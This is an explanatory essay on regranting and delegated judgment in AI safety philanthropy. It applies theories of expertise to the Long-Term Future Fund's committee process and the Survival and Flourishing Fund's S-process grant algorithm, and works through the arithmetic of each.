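# Regranting and delegated judgment in AI safety philanthropy

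## Why funders hand over grant decisions, and what expertise they lack

Regranting means giving money to someone else, who then decides which projects receive it. It is one of several ways a donor can hand all or part of a grant decision to people who know the field better. Such arrangements are common in philanthropy that aims to reduce risks from artificial intelligence (AI). The funder is the person or organization that supplies the money, and a delegate is anyone who takes over any part of the decision.

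Suppose a donor who made her money in software has $500,000 to give this year and receives two applications. One is from a group doing interpretability research, which tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs by studying its internal computations. The other is from a policy institute that wants to hire two people to draft rules for reporting AI accidents. She can read both applications, but she cannot tell whether the interpretability group's method would work on the models that matter, whether somebody tried it two years ago and gave up, or whether the institute's rules have any chance of reaching a legislator. Even if she knew all this, she would still have to weigh a research result against a change in the law, and people in the field disagree about how the two compare.

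Even a donor who knew the field well would have reasons to delegate. Reading two hundred applications takes months, and a working researcher hears about promising projects through colleagues long before anyone writes an application (grantmakers call this stream of possible grants dealflow). Donors who delegate because they lack expertise have a further problem, since the same lack makes it harder to pick the right delegate.

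### Kinds of expertise

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes levels of expertise that help describe what the donor lacks. It bases them on sociologists' own experience of studying scientists. A sociologist who sets out to study physicists starts with no expertise in physics. With work, she can gain interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with physicists and analyse what they do. She rarely gains contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to physics itself.

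Certificates are a poor guide to who has which kind of expertise. The standard example is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how rainwater moved over the fells. Collins and Evans count this as contributory expertise, in some respects greater than that of the government scientists, who were reluctant to listen. To combine the two bodies of knowledge, they argue, it is enough for one side to have interactional expertise in the other's field, but only that side can then take responsibility for combining them. The software donor faces two bodies of contributory expertise, one about neural networks and one about legislation, and has interactional expertise in neither, so only somebody else could combine them into a single judgment.

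The funder does have some referred expertise, though, meaning expertise from one field applied to another. The model case is the director of a very large scientific project. *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'* (Collins and Sanders, 2007) draws on interviews with two such directors to examine their position. They must make technical decisions about sciences in which they have never done research, and the scientists who do the research must accept those decisions. According to the paper, they manage this by combining interactional expertise with what they learned from doing research in another science.

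Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, later divided referred expertise into two kinds. Technical referred expertise is technical knowledge carried over from another field, and it works only if the person also has interactional expertise in the new one. Our donor's knowledge of software is close to some of what interpretability researchers do, but she cannot safely apply it without understanding their debates, and it is barely relevant to the policy institute. The second kind, referred discrimination, is knowledge of how experts behave. A manager who has spent years among scientists knows that advocates of an approach often insist that it is simple and ready to use and that rival ideas cannot work, and she knows when to discount such claims. A donor who has run engineering teams probably has some of this knowledge.

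Donors who follow a field from outside also risk overconfidence. People just outside a scientific dispute tend to become certain sooner than the people inside it, because their sources condense and simplify it. Collins and Evans use the phrase "distance lends enchantment" for this effect. A donor who follows AI safety through newsletters may well feel surer about interpretability than the researchers do.

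Referred discrimination is one form of meta-expertise, the ability to judge who is an expert and how far to trust them. The other forms vary widely in how much knowledge they require. Anyone can assess a speaker's demeanour and apparent honesty, but Collins and colleagues consider this too unreliable to contribute to a technical question. People with local knowledge do better. Residents near the Sellafield nuclear plant, for example, doubted its reassurances because they remembered it being less than open before. The most discerning form is the one scientists use on each other. Gravitational-wave physicists judged colleagues' experimental results partly by whether they had worked with the experimenters, by the experimenters' history of failures and by inside information. This skill comes only with immersion in the community, and so with interactional expertise. A donor is therefore the person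 least likely to have the kind of meta-expertise that would help her most in choosing a delegate.

An interpretability researcher has contributory expertise in her own specialism, interactional expertise in neighbouring ones, and a well-informed opinion of her colleagues. But Collins and Evans count scientists outside their specialism as members of the general public, so she may be little better placed than the donor to judge the policy institute.

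A professional grantmaker is harder to classify. Someone who reads applications and talks to researchers all week can acquire interactional expertise across several areas without contributing to any, and may have referred expertise from an earlier career. According to Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise*, few social roles allow this; most people learn the language of a practice by taking part in it. Collins and colleagues regard peer reviewers and committee members as mainly interactional experts who still clearly contribute, and they admit they have not settled where the border between interactional and contributory expertise lies in such cases. They also doubt that a purely interactional expert should, in many circumstances, hold the power that goes with a practitioner's responsibility. This doubt applies to grantmakers because they hold a good deal of power over practitioners.

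Collins and colleagues separate the technical side of a decision, which concerns what is true, from the political side, which concerns preferences and priorities, and they list philanthropists on the political side. A person can send a proxy to represent her preferences, but an expert can send a substitute only if the substitute is equally expert. Although the scheme is about public decisions, which differ from private giving, it describes the donor's task rather well. She needs no expertise to decide how much she cares about catastrophic risk compared with nearer harms, but whether an interpretability method works is a technical matter. Collins and colleagues also leave it to experts to decide which kinds of expertise a problem calls for, which leads them to ask, "Who is the body of experts who chooses the experts?" They propose a panel of practitioners and social scientists who study expertise,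 which few donors have available.

### The novice/expert problem

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* whether a novice can have good reason to believe one of two disagreeing experts over the other. He assumes that time, cost or ability prevents the novice from becoming an expert before the decision is due. Donors are in the same position. Scientists can appraise each other by comparing answers, but a novice has no answers of her own, or none she trusts enough to use.

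Trust can still rest on evidence. A juror who did not see the crime can ask whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman identifies five sources of evidence for similar checks on intellectual experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record.

A novice can try to judge experts by their arguments, but many of the premises are esoteric, meaning that she cannot check whether they are true. It is just as hard for her to judge whether the premises support the conclusion. Goldman thinks she can still learn something indirectly. If one expert answers every point the other raises, and the other has no reply to the first expert's points, that is some evidence that the first knows more, even if the novice cannot assess any of the answers. Speed and fluency are much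 weaker evidence, because a skilled debater can show both without knowing much. Even this indirect method is hard to use on grant applications, because the interpretability group and the policy institute never debate each other. Each submits its own written case, and the donor mainly sees how well it is written.

She might instead ask around and count the endorsements. Goldman's treatment of this is the most formal part of his paper. Let H be the claim that the interpretability project deserves the money. The weight that an adviser X adds by believing H is a likelihood ratio:

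P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

When a second adviser, Y, agrees, the donor should multiply that ratio by another:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when it is true, the second ratio equals one, and Y's agreement adds no evidence about H. Suppose X endorses 80% of good projects and 40% of bad ones. Her endorsement doubles the odds that a project is good, for example from even to 2 to 1. If a second adviser with the same endorsement rates reaches his view independently and also endorses the project, the odds double again to 4 to 1. If he instead repeats X's opinion nine times in ten, whether or not the project is good, his agreement leaves the odds at 2 to 1, and so would the agreement of twenty more advisers like him.

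A donor's advisers don't need to be fully independent of one another. An adviser who hears another expert's reasons, looks for flaws that expert missed and ends up agreeing does add weight, because he might have caught a mistake. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the formal argument to the contrary rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that it is not true in general that opinions add nothing unless they are independent. But he too accepts that deciding by counting experts on each side is often a bad idea. Even if he is right about the formal argument, the practical worry remains in a small field. Researchers who trained under the same few people and read the same few forums can produce ten endorsements that go back to one conversation, and a donor has no easy way of finding out.

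Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement. Established authorities certify a newcomer once she has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental, so a credential is only as reliable as their grasp of the fundamentals. People in AI safety still disagree about what the fundamentals are. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can run experiments on neural networks, but weak evidence that the experiments will make anyone safer. Judging by credentials can also miss real expertise, such as that of the Cumbrian farmers, who had no certificates.

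An expert's interests are often relatively easy for an outsider to discover, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But checking for interests does not help the donor choose between her two applicants, because both want the money. The people best able to assess them are likely to be friends, former colleagues or rivals for the same grants. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because confirmation from others in the field is then worth little. One of his examples is a research community that habitually overstates its evidence to improve its chances of funding. Asking more AI safety researchers whether AI safety research is valuable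 will not expose a bias of that sort.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best of the five sources. A novice can use it because some claims that only specialists can assess at first can later be checked by anyone. Only specialists can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and see. If an expert is repeatedly right about such claims, the novice can recognise that she knows something without learning any astronomy. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are a great many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses one medicine out of thousands.

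A funder of AI safety has few clear outcomes against which to check anyone's judgment. She wants to lower the chance of catastrophe, but a year without one looks the same whether or not her grant helped. She can see whether a group published its result, whether other researchers took it up, or whether the technique failed on larger models as a sceptic had predicted. These are useful to know, but they are only indirect evidence of whether the grant reduced the risk. Luck is also harder to rule out than in the medical case. If most grants achieve little and a few achieve a lot, one famous success among thirty grants may reflect either skill or luck.

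Goldman adds that once a novice has verified a few experts by their record, she can ask them about others whose record she cannot check, and so come to trust many more experts. Delegation in philanthropy relies on such referrals. How often funders have first tested the skill of the people they rely on is a separate question.

### Three forms of delegation

Funders in AI safety have used three arrangements. The oldest, which also requires the least from donors, is a pooled fund run by a committee. Many donors pay into the fund, and a small team of fund managers reads the applications and decides together, as the Long-Term Future Fund did. Donors decide whether and how much to give each year. They have no say over individual grants, and usually none over who sits on the committee, because the organisation that runs the fund appoints the members.

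An algorithm can also combine the judgments of several advisers, who need not agree. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* describes how the fund, which directs the money of a few large donors, does this. Its advisers, called recommenders, state how much each further dollar to each project would be worth, and the funders state in the same form how much they wish to defer to each recommender. An algorithm turns both sets of numbers into grants, though in the round that the announcement covers, the funders could still adjust the final amounts. A funder who chooses and weights recommenders this way has to judge, in numbers, the relative merits of people whose field she does not know.

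In the third arrangement, the funder gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who can each spend the money at their own discretion, subject to a light check. The FTX Future Fund and later Manifund, an online funding platform, used this arrangement. The funder decides who receives a budget and how large it is, and she or the intermediary organisation can usually stop a grant that is illegal or plainly harmful. A regrantor does not have to persuade anyone else of a project's merits before funding it.

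The arrangements also differ in how they handle disagreement among judges, and Goldman's point about independence applies differently to each. A committee talks until it can decide, which lets members catch each other's errors but also lets them defer to whoever speaks most confidently. The algorithm can preserve a lone judge's enthusiasm as a number, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders revise their figures after discussion. With individual budgets, nothing combines the judgments, so ten regrantors can make ten unrelated grants, or they can all hear of the same project from the same friend.

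In all three cases the funder still makes at least one decision about people: which fund to support, which judges to weight heavily, or whom to trust with a budget. Instead of choosing between an interpretability group and a policy institute, the software donor must use the same five sources of evidence to choose between delegates who would disagree about which to fund. A recurring question in the history of these arrangements is what a funder must still know after delegating, and whether someone who could not judge the projects is in a position to know it.

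## The Long-Term Future Fund's committee of part-time specialists, 2017 to 2025

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Anyone could donate to the fund. It aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, chiefly by reducing the risk of catastrophes from AI and pandemics, and in its later years the managers concentrated mostly on AI.

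Nick Beckstead led the fund for its first two grant rounds. He gave mostly to established organisations and published little about his reasons, according to Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). By November 2018 a committee had taken over. It made more grants, to more speculative projects, and explained them at much greater length. *Long Term Future Fund ask us anything*, a public question session from December 2020, lists five volunteer managers: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal.

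EA Funds, the CEA project that housed the Long-Term Future Fund and several others, recruited new managers privately between December 2020 and February 2021. *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Vollmer and Deere, 2021) announced a team of three, Bergal (chair), Habryka and Gleave. One reader thought the private process was sensible for that round but asked for a public form next time, because some suitable people would not know anyone who could nominate them.

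### How the managers decided on a grant

Anyone could apply, and until 2021 the managers reviewed applications in three rounds a year, with around 50 in each. Bergal replaced the rounds with rolling applications, which she thinks brought in good projects that other funders never had a chance to support (*Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, 2023). The chair assigned each application to one manager, the principal investigator, who read it closely and might also interview the applicant, read earlier work, contact references or consult outside experts.

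The investigator then scored the application from −5 to +5, and other managers could add scores. The managers approved the grant if the average score exceeded a threshold. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023) puts the threshold at 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, a spin-off that the managers announced in 2023, uses the same scale, and its *Our grantmaking process* gives a likely threshold between 2.5 and 3.

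If the investigator gave an application +5 and two colleagues gave it +2 and +1, the average would be about 2.7, which would have been enough for funding in the spring of 2023 but not in August. One manager's strong support could therefore get a doubtful application funded, though less easily as the threshold rose.

The bar rose because money ran short. Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their cost from the top. With $5 million to spend over six months, the managers could fund everything down to a score of about 2.5, and with $7.5 million, down to 2.0. Managers mostly scored applications to judge whether they would clear the bar, not to estimate how much good they would do, and they scored carefully only when an application was close. That is a reasonable way to save time on a yes-or-no decision, but it makes the scores a poor record of how much better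 the managers expected their best grants to be than their marginal ones, which anyone testing their judgment later would want to know.

Conflicts of interest were common because the managers worked in the field they funded. In 2019 they noted conflicts in their voting spreadsheet, and the other managers decided whether the conflicted manager should withdraw. Any manager could veto any grant. CEA's general policy dealt mainly with financial and professional ties, so in February 2020 the managers drafted a stricter supplement, *Request for Feedback*. It would require managers to disclose some conflicts to colleagues and the fund to publish others alongside the grant. The most serious conflicts would rule the grant out.

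A later internal version made withdrawal the default but kept an exception. In its example, an applicant for a technical AI safety grant shares a house with the only manager who knows that research area. The managers would discuss the conflict, perhaps bring in an outsider, and then possibly make the grant anyway, because they preferred a conflicted evaluation to none.

Formally, the managers only made recommendations. CEA held the money and, according to *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), the forum post announcing the April 2019 round, still had to check whether each grant fitted its charitable purposes and was practical to pay. The managers recommended 23 grants worth $923,150 in that round, and EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) records 21 payments worth $875,150. One of the two missing grants, $20,000 for work to prevent burnout among people working on catastrophic risks, did not meet the legal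 requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, but CEA declined it as outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor who knew of the application then funded it. Another private donor funded the second missing grant before CEA had decided whether to approve it.

### Practitioners with a few hours a week

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund in its last years, has described its approach as relying largely on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it supported, such as safety research, policy or running an organisation, and only a minority on grants. He doubts that full-time grantmaking is a good way to develop deep views about the field. In Collins and Evans's terms, the fund wanted contributory rather than merely interactional experts to make the decisions.

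Contributory expertise is narrow, though, and some of the projects funded in 2019 fell outside the managers' own. Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student who was trying to define mathematically how much an AI system changes its surroundings, so that designers could limit it. Habryka admired how Turner had taught himself the field, but thought this line of research very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. He recommended the grant because other researchers he trusted were excited by the work, and wrote that he would probably not have done so without them. On the technical question he was, in his own words, "mostly deferring to other researchers", so donors who had delegated the decision to him were relying, for the hardest part of it, on people they had never heard of.

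Alex Zhu, another manager at the time, recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers. He said of each that their research direction was promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. He disclosed that he had co-founded a company with one of them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that received $50,000 in the same round, were to assess the quality of all three people's work, so the outside check came from the same small network.

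The thesis also made managers' time scarce. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and funded 34, for about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263, for about $9.1 million. Bergal reports that managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund during that later period, when EA Funds had one full-time employee, Parikh. If five managers had each worked six hours a week, they would have had less than two hours for each application, including interviews and reference calls.

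The shortage delayed replies to applicants. The median reply between January 2022 and April 2023 took 29 days, and the mean across the fund's history was 54 days, because a few people waited a very long time. Bergal changed the application form to warn that the managers might miss an applicant's deadline. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 made matters worse, since it removed a large source of money for the field, sent more applicants to the fund and raised the stakes of each decision.

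By 2023 most applications went by default to a single manager, with Bergal as a second reader. The fund had lost much of the benefit of a committee, because averaging scores can cancel out one person's mistakes only if several people read the application. Bergal describes a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", and one remedy she considered was turning the fund into a collection of independent regrantors.

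She was also not convinced that good researchers should do grantmaking at all, which made it harder for her to recruit them. Time spent on applications takes them away from the work the fund exists to support. A former manager who replied to her wanted EA Funds to hire people with more time and less expertise. This manager had left because of other commitments, and had stayed away after growing sceptical of moving money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision".

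The managers' limited time also restricted the kinds of grants they could make. In the 2020 question session, they said their light process suited small grants, and Habryka doubted they could evaluate a new organisation well enough to justify giving it $500,000 a year.

The committee was not fully independent of larger funders. About 40% of the fund's money had come from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in AI safety, where Bergal also worked. *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) set out a plan to separate the two, partly because some managers thought they should give more weight to Open Philanthropy's views than Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary. A large donor presumably gives through a committee to get an independent opinion, and the committee's opinion is less independent if it tries to guess what the donor thinks.

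The fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million over its lifetime, according to its successor's announcement, as reported in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The public database lists only 700 of them. The bulletin puts the fund's giving at around $5–6 million a year through 2024, although individual years could differ widely, as the figures above show. In 2025 the fund made 20 grants worth $1,156,340. The totals alone don't show whether the managers had run short of money, time or projects they liked. EA Funds closed the fund in August 2026 and replaced it with one that has a full-time head.

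Bergal, the fund's chair, named seven public grantees as standouts, including the prediction-market site Manifold Markets, the research training programme SERI MATS and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Seven out of several hundred is roughly what one would expect from hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that most grants will achieve little because a few should achieve enough to justify the rest. But Bergal chose the seven herself, in a short section of a post that was mostly about the fund's problems.

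### The 2019 write-ups

For a time the fund was unusually open about its reasoning. The manager most excited about a grant wrote its public explanation, and Habryka in particular tried to give his real reasons, including those that were hard to defend in public. The April 2019 round drew more than 180 comments. One reader found the write-ups more informative than a typical report by GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its published analyses, while others thought the reasons for the grants were bad.

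The most disputed grant, one of the two that CEA never paid, offered $28,000 to print copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction that teaches scientific reasoning, as prizes for about 650 participants in two mathematics competitions. Habryka argued that many of the most capable people in the community, including some of the fund's managers, had joined after reading it, and that gifted teenagers were a promising audience. He admitted that he did not know the applicant and had received no strong endorsement of him, and called this the weakest part of the argument.

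One critic replied that the grant felt right but lacked evidence. The critic argued that the books, at about $43 a copy, cost far more than obvious alternatives, had little to do with effective altruism, and would teach reasoning to people who had just won medals for it. Another commenter worried about the fund's reputation. Habryka answered that persuading teenagers to join a movement would be wrong, that the organisers wanted only this book, and that mathematical talent is different from clear thinking about the world.

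His main evidence was weaker than he seems to have thought. The community includes readers the book won over but none who put it down after a chapter, so its members' experience is a poor guide to what a typical medallist would get from it. Some of the people weighing that evidence had themselves been won over by the book. This case fits Goldman's worry about a bias shared by a whole field well, and a committee drawn from that community was poorly placed to notice the bias.

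The two sides also disagreed about what a fund manager owes donors. The critic wanted evidence that outsiders could check, or at least strong public reasoning where evidence was lacking. Habryka thought that grantmakers should back whatever they believe is most effective, even if the evidence for it is hard to communicate, and then explain as much as they can. He has a point, since a donor who insists on checking every grant loses most of the benefit of delegating. But without such checks, donors can rely only on the managers' general reputation, and the write-ups were one of the few ways to test it.

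Informed readers could see where they disagreed with the managers. The next round, EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), gave $415,697 to 13 grantees. Afterward, a commenter in the thread *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest* asked why the AI safety researchers they would have funded differed so much from the managers' choices. The commenter knew the field mainly through public forums and had little private information. Evan Hubinger, one of the five people the commenter named, later became a manager of the fund.

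Once applications multiplied, the managers no longer had time to write at this length. Bergal stopped requiring the reports, and for a while a bare database replaced them. She also allowed some grants to stay unpublished. She acknowledged that these changes meant some loss of public knowledge, but thought them worthwhile because they allowed more and better grants.

### Sempere's review of the early grants

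In 2021, Nuño Sempere checked the outcomes of the grants from November 2018 and April 2019, which were at least two years old by then. He briefly searched for each grantee on Google and two community forums and consulted few other people, aiming for most of the value of a full evaluation with a fifth of the effort. He left out five grants worth $195,000, about a fifth of the money, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the review, had received $70,000 in the April round. Sempere sorted the other 23 grants as follows.

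| Sempere's verdict | Money | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | $178,500 (22%) | 6 (26%) |
| Met expectations | $147,250 (18%) | 5 (22%) |
| Fell short of hopes | $80,000 (10%) | 3 (13%) |
| Failed | $110,000 (13%) | 3 (13%) |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 (36%) | 6 (26%) |

Sempere gives a success rate of 30 to 40%. The counts are slightly higher, with 11 of the 23 grants (48%), accounting for 41% of the money, doing at least as well as expected. Most of the uncertainty comes from six grants about which he found very little. The number of successes could range from 11, if all six failed, to 17, if all six went well. Sempere at first assumed that a lack of information meant failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

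Sempere's ratings depend on what he expected, which he does not define in numbers. He rates Miles's $39,000 grant as more successful than expected because the average audience of Miles's videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 views, at a cost to the fund of perhaps 7 cents a view. The grant's value depends on whether the videos produce researchers or donors, or change society more broadly, which Sempere says remains uncertain and difficult to measure. He rates a community centre in Moscow as having done as well as expected, largely on the basis of its organiser's own account.

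The overall rate slightly disappointed him, though he suggests it may mean the managers were taking the right amount of risk. His categories cannot settle this, because the success of hits-based giving depends on the size of the largest successes, and a fund could do as expected on half its grants without a single hit. He also had no comparison with the applicants who were turned down, so the review cannot show that the managers chose better than someone else would have from the same applicants.

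Sempere's most useful finding may be that grantees seemed to succeed much more often when they had already done the kind of work they proposed. If that holds beyond this small sample, it slightly weakens the case for specialist managers, because a donor with no knowledge of AI can often check whether an applicant has done that kind of work before, such as making videos. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done a similar review. Donors had been relying on the managers' track record even though nobody had compiled it.

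### Applicants whom other funders had refused

By 2023 new funders were entering the field, and some wealthy donors were considering choosing projects themselves. Zhang (2023) warned them in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that if a fairly well-known project still lacks money, there is a decent chance that an established funder has already rejected it, sometimes for reasons the funder cannot publish. Economists call this problem adverse selection. Better-informed funders have already sorted the options, and newcomers see the ones left over.

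An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Of 100 applicants, 30 are good. An established fund accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so 63% of its grants are good. It rejects 6 good applicants and 56 bad ones. A new funder with the same skill then reviews those 62 applications and accepts about 5 of the good ones and 11 of the bad ones, so 30% of its grants are good.

Zhang, a manager at the fund, gave anonymised examples of why it rejected applications. One academic described a research idea as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that researchers there commonly studied it. Another applicant had already received a grant and produced neither results nor an explanation. In other cases the managers found credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or harm to colleagues. They kept such reasons private because some of the information was confidential,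 publishing it could seem cruel, and the prospect of publicity would deter good applicants. Some donors told a manager that they had funded a project because they were sure the fund would do so and they could act faster, but in several of those cases the fund had already rejected it.

A reply from Manifund's side disputed how much this matters. A university choosing a class needs high average quality, whereas an early investor in start-ups can fund 99 duds as long as it does not miss the one company that grows a thousandfold. On this view AI safety grants resemble the second case, and funders should refuse less. Manifold Markets was the example: it looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for its early funding, and two other programmes had turned it down. (Bergal lists the same company among her own fund's best grants, so the committee did not always refuse sketchy applicants.)

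Another commenter objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant in this field can do active harm, for instance by paying someone careless with dangerous information. A respondent on Manifund's side compared two hypothetical cases. If 100 projects include one worth +1,000, four worth −100 each, and 95 worth nothing, funding all of them yields +600. If two are worth +1,000 each, three are worth −1,000 each, and the rest are worth nothing, funding all of them yields −1,000, and careful filtering matters a great deal. The respondent thought the first case was closer to the truth, but nobody in the exchange had data on how often grants do serious harm.

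Zhang's warning is strongest where the refusal rests on facts about the applicant. A newcomer who has not heard about faked data cannot discover it by reading the proposal more carefully, but can easily ask the earlier funder. The warning is a much weaker answer to critics who think the managers were too cautious. Zhang says the main reason for refusals was the managers' view that the expected results did not justify the expense, a judgment that did not depend on private information. Zhang also admits to having been too cautious in one case. While still looking into some minor concerns about an applicant, Zhang learned that another funder had gone ahead, apparently without the same checks, and none of the worries came true.

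The invented example supports the critics in one respect. The second funder's grants look poor on average, but they fund about 5 of the 6 good projects that the first fund missed. This happens only if the two funders make different mistakes, and Zhang accepts that grantmakers who coordinate closely are more likely to make the same ones. A new funder therefore does best to ask the established fund what it knows about an applicant but judge the project independently. It cannot always learn about earlier rejections from applicants, since some never mention them.

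## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, 2019 to 2025

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made its first grants in late 2019, one enthusiastic judge is usually enough to get an application funded. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, averaged their scores, so an application that one manager loved could fail because the others were lukewarm. Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped found Skype. He developed the fund's procedure for recommending grants with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, and Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund. According to the fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, they named it the S-process because its users work with an app that simulates the grants their opinions would produce. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, uses a version of the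 same process.

The first round distributed $2.01 million. Two rounds in 2021 distributed more than $19 million combined, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and the single round in 2025 distributed nearly $35 million. Tallinn has often given more than the fund led applicants to expect. In the first half of 2023, for example, the fund estimated $10 million and the total was $21 million.

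### How the software turns opinions into grants

A round begins with the choice of recommenders, usually six. For the second round of 2021, Tallinn looked for candidates with different outlooks, mixed newcomers with past recommenders, and made the final selection partly at random.

Each recommender reads applications and draws a marginal value function for each project, a curve showing how much the next dollar is worth given what the project has already received. The curve slopes downward because a group's first $50,000 may pay for its only researcher, while its tenth $50,000 may pay for something it could do without. In 2021, recommenders could also put a value on "hold", an imaginary applicant that represented saving the money for a later round.

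The software then gives each recommender a budget and spends the budgets in turns until they run out. On each turn, it assigns a little of one recommender's money to the project where that person's curve is highest, counting what the other recommenders have already given. *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2024) gives the amount per turn as $1,000.

The funder also draws curves, one for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct the next dollar. Together these curves set the recommenders' budgets, and he does not need to draw any for projects.

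After the first simulation, the recommenders look at the result, vote on which projects to discuss, debate them and redraw their curves, and the app recalculates the grants. They repeat this over several meetings, and their figures are locked at the last one. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the funders adjust their curves for recommenders in the same way, and can then change the final amounts by hand.

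A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose two recommenders direct $150,000 each. The first values project A at 1.0 for its first dollar, falling in a straight line to 0 at $200,000. She values project B at 0.6, falling to 0 at $120,000. If A has received x thousand dollars and B has received y thousand, the value of the next dollar is:

A: 1 − x/200

B: 0.6 − y/200

Her first $80,000 goes to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more than B's first. At that point, the next dollar to either is worth 0.6. Both curves then fall at the same rate, so A and B split her remaining $70,000 equally. A ends with $115,000 and B with $35,000, and the next dollar to either would be worth 0.425. The second recommender values only project C, which gets his whole $150,000.

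No project in this example has the support of both recommenders, so none would be funded if every grant required both to agree. The S-process funds all three because each recommender spends a separate budget, and the second recommender's indifference to A does not reduce A's funding.

A project with broad but mild support, however, can get no money. Suppose both recommenders value the first dollar to a new project, D, at 0.4, and the second recommender still values C above 0.4 after giving it $150,000. D gets nothing, because both budgets run out before D becomes either recommender's best option. Yet the average value of D's first dollar is 0.4, while B's is only 0.3 because one recommender gives B no value. A committee that averaged these valuations would rank D above B.

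The system is meant to favour, in the fund's words, "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and the fund warns readers not to take the grants as the group's average opinion. This suits a field in which expertise is narrow. If only one of six recommenders knows enough mathematics to recognise a brilliant but strange proposal, the other five cannot dilute her judgment. It also suits hits-based giving, because projects with a small chance of enormous success often look foolish to most judges.

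### What the funder still decides

In the example both recommenders had the same budget. Now suppose the funder values the first dollar given to the first recommender at 1.0, with the value of each additional dollar falling to 0 at $400,000. For the second recommender, the value starts at 0.75 and falls to 0 at $300,000. If the funder has $300,000 to spend, the first recommender directs $200,000 and the second $100,000. A's grant rises to $140,000 and B's to $60,000, while C's falls by a third to $100,000. C gets less because the funder trusts the second recommender somewhat less, although nobody has changed their mind about any project.

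To draw those curves well, Tallinn has to know how good each recommender's judgment is and how quickly each will run out of good ideas. The process gives him more evidence than a list of credentials would, because he can see what a recommender would fund at different budgets and can talk to recommenders as much as he likes. But he still faces Goldman's novice/expert problem.

A comparison from 2023 suggests that an applicant's funding depends heavily on who the recommenders are. In the second half of that year Tallinn was also the largest funder of Lightspeed Grants, which had different recommenders but a similar pool of applicants and about as much money ($9.62 million, against $9.16 million from the fund's own round). Lightspeed decided first, recommending $16,154 for the Center for AI Safety and $29,400 for Timaeus, a research group. The fund's recommenders then recommended $893,000 and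 $426,000 respectively. Part of the gap may reflect different aims, or an expectation at Lightspeed that the fund would pay.

The funder can also ignore the result. Before the same round finished, Tallinn gave $1 million to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for which the S-process later recommended $223,000. The process can serve several funders at once, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, took part alongside him. Its share, about $1.5 million, went to four organisations. One was the Oxford China Policy Lab, for which the process recommended $252,000 from the institute and $1,000 from Tallinn.

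### A recommender's view of the 2021 round

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was one of six recommenders in the second round of 2021, which allocated $9.6 million. He has described the work in detail. Habryka and Beth Barnes also served under their own names, and the other three stayed anonymous.

The work included four meetings of several hours each, further conversations with other recommenders, calls with applicants and many hours of reading. Mowshowitz thought this was a lot of time but far too little for the sums involved. Usually one recommender investigated each applicant, for a few hours at most, and some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants on very little evidence. When recommenders lacked time, they relied on impressions they already had, which favoured people they or their friends knew. More than half the money went to organisations that openly identified with effective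 altruism, although the fund has no formal tie to the movement and Mowshowitz does not consider himself part of it.

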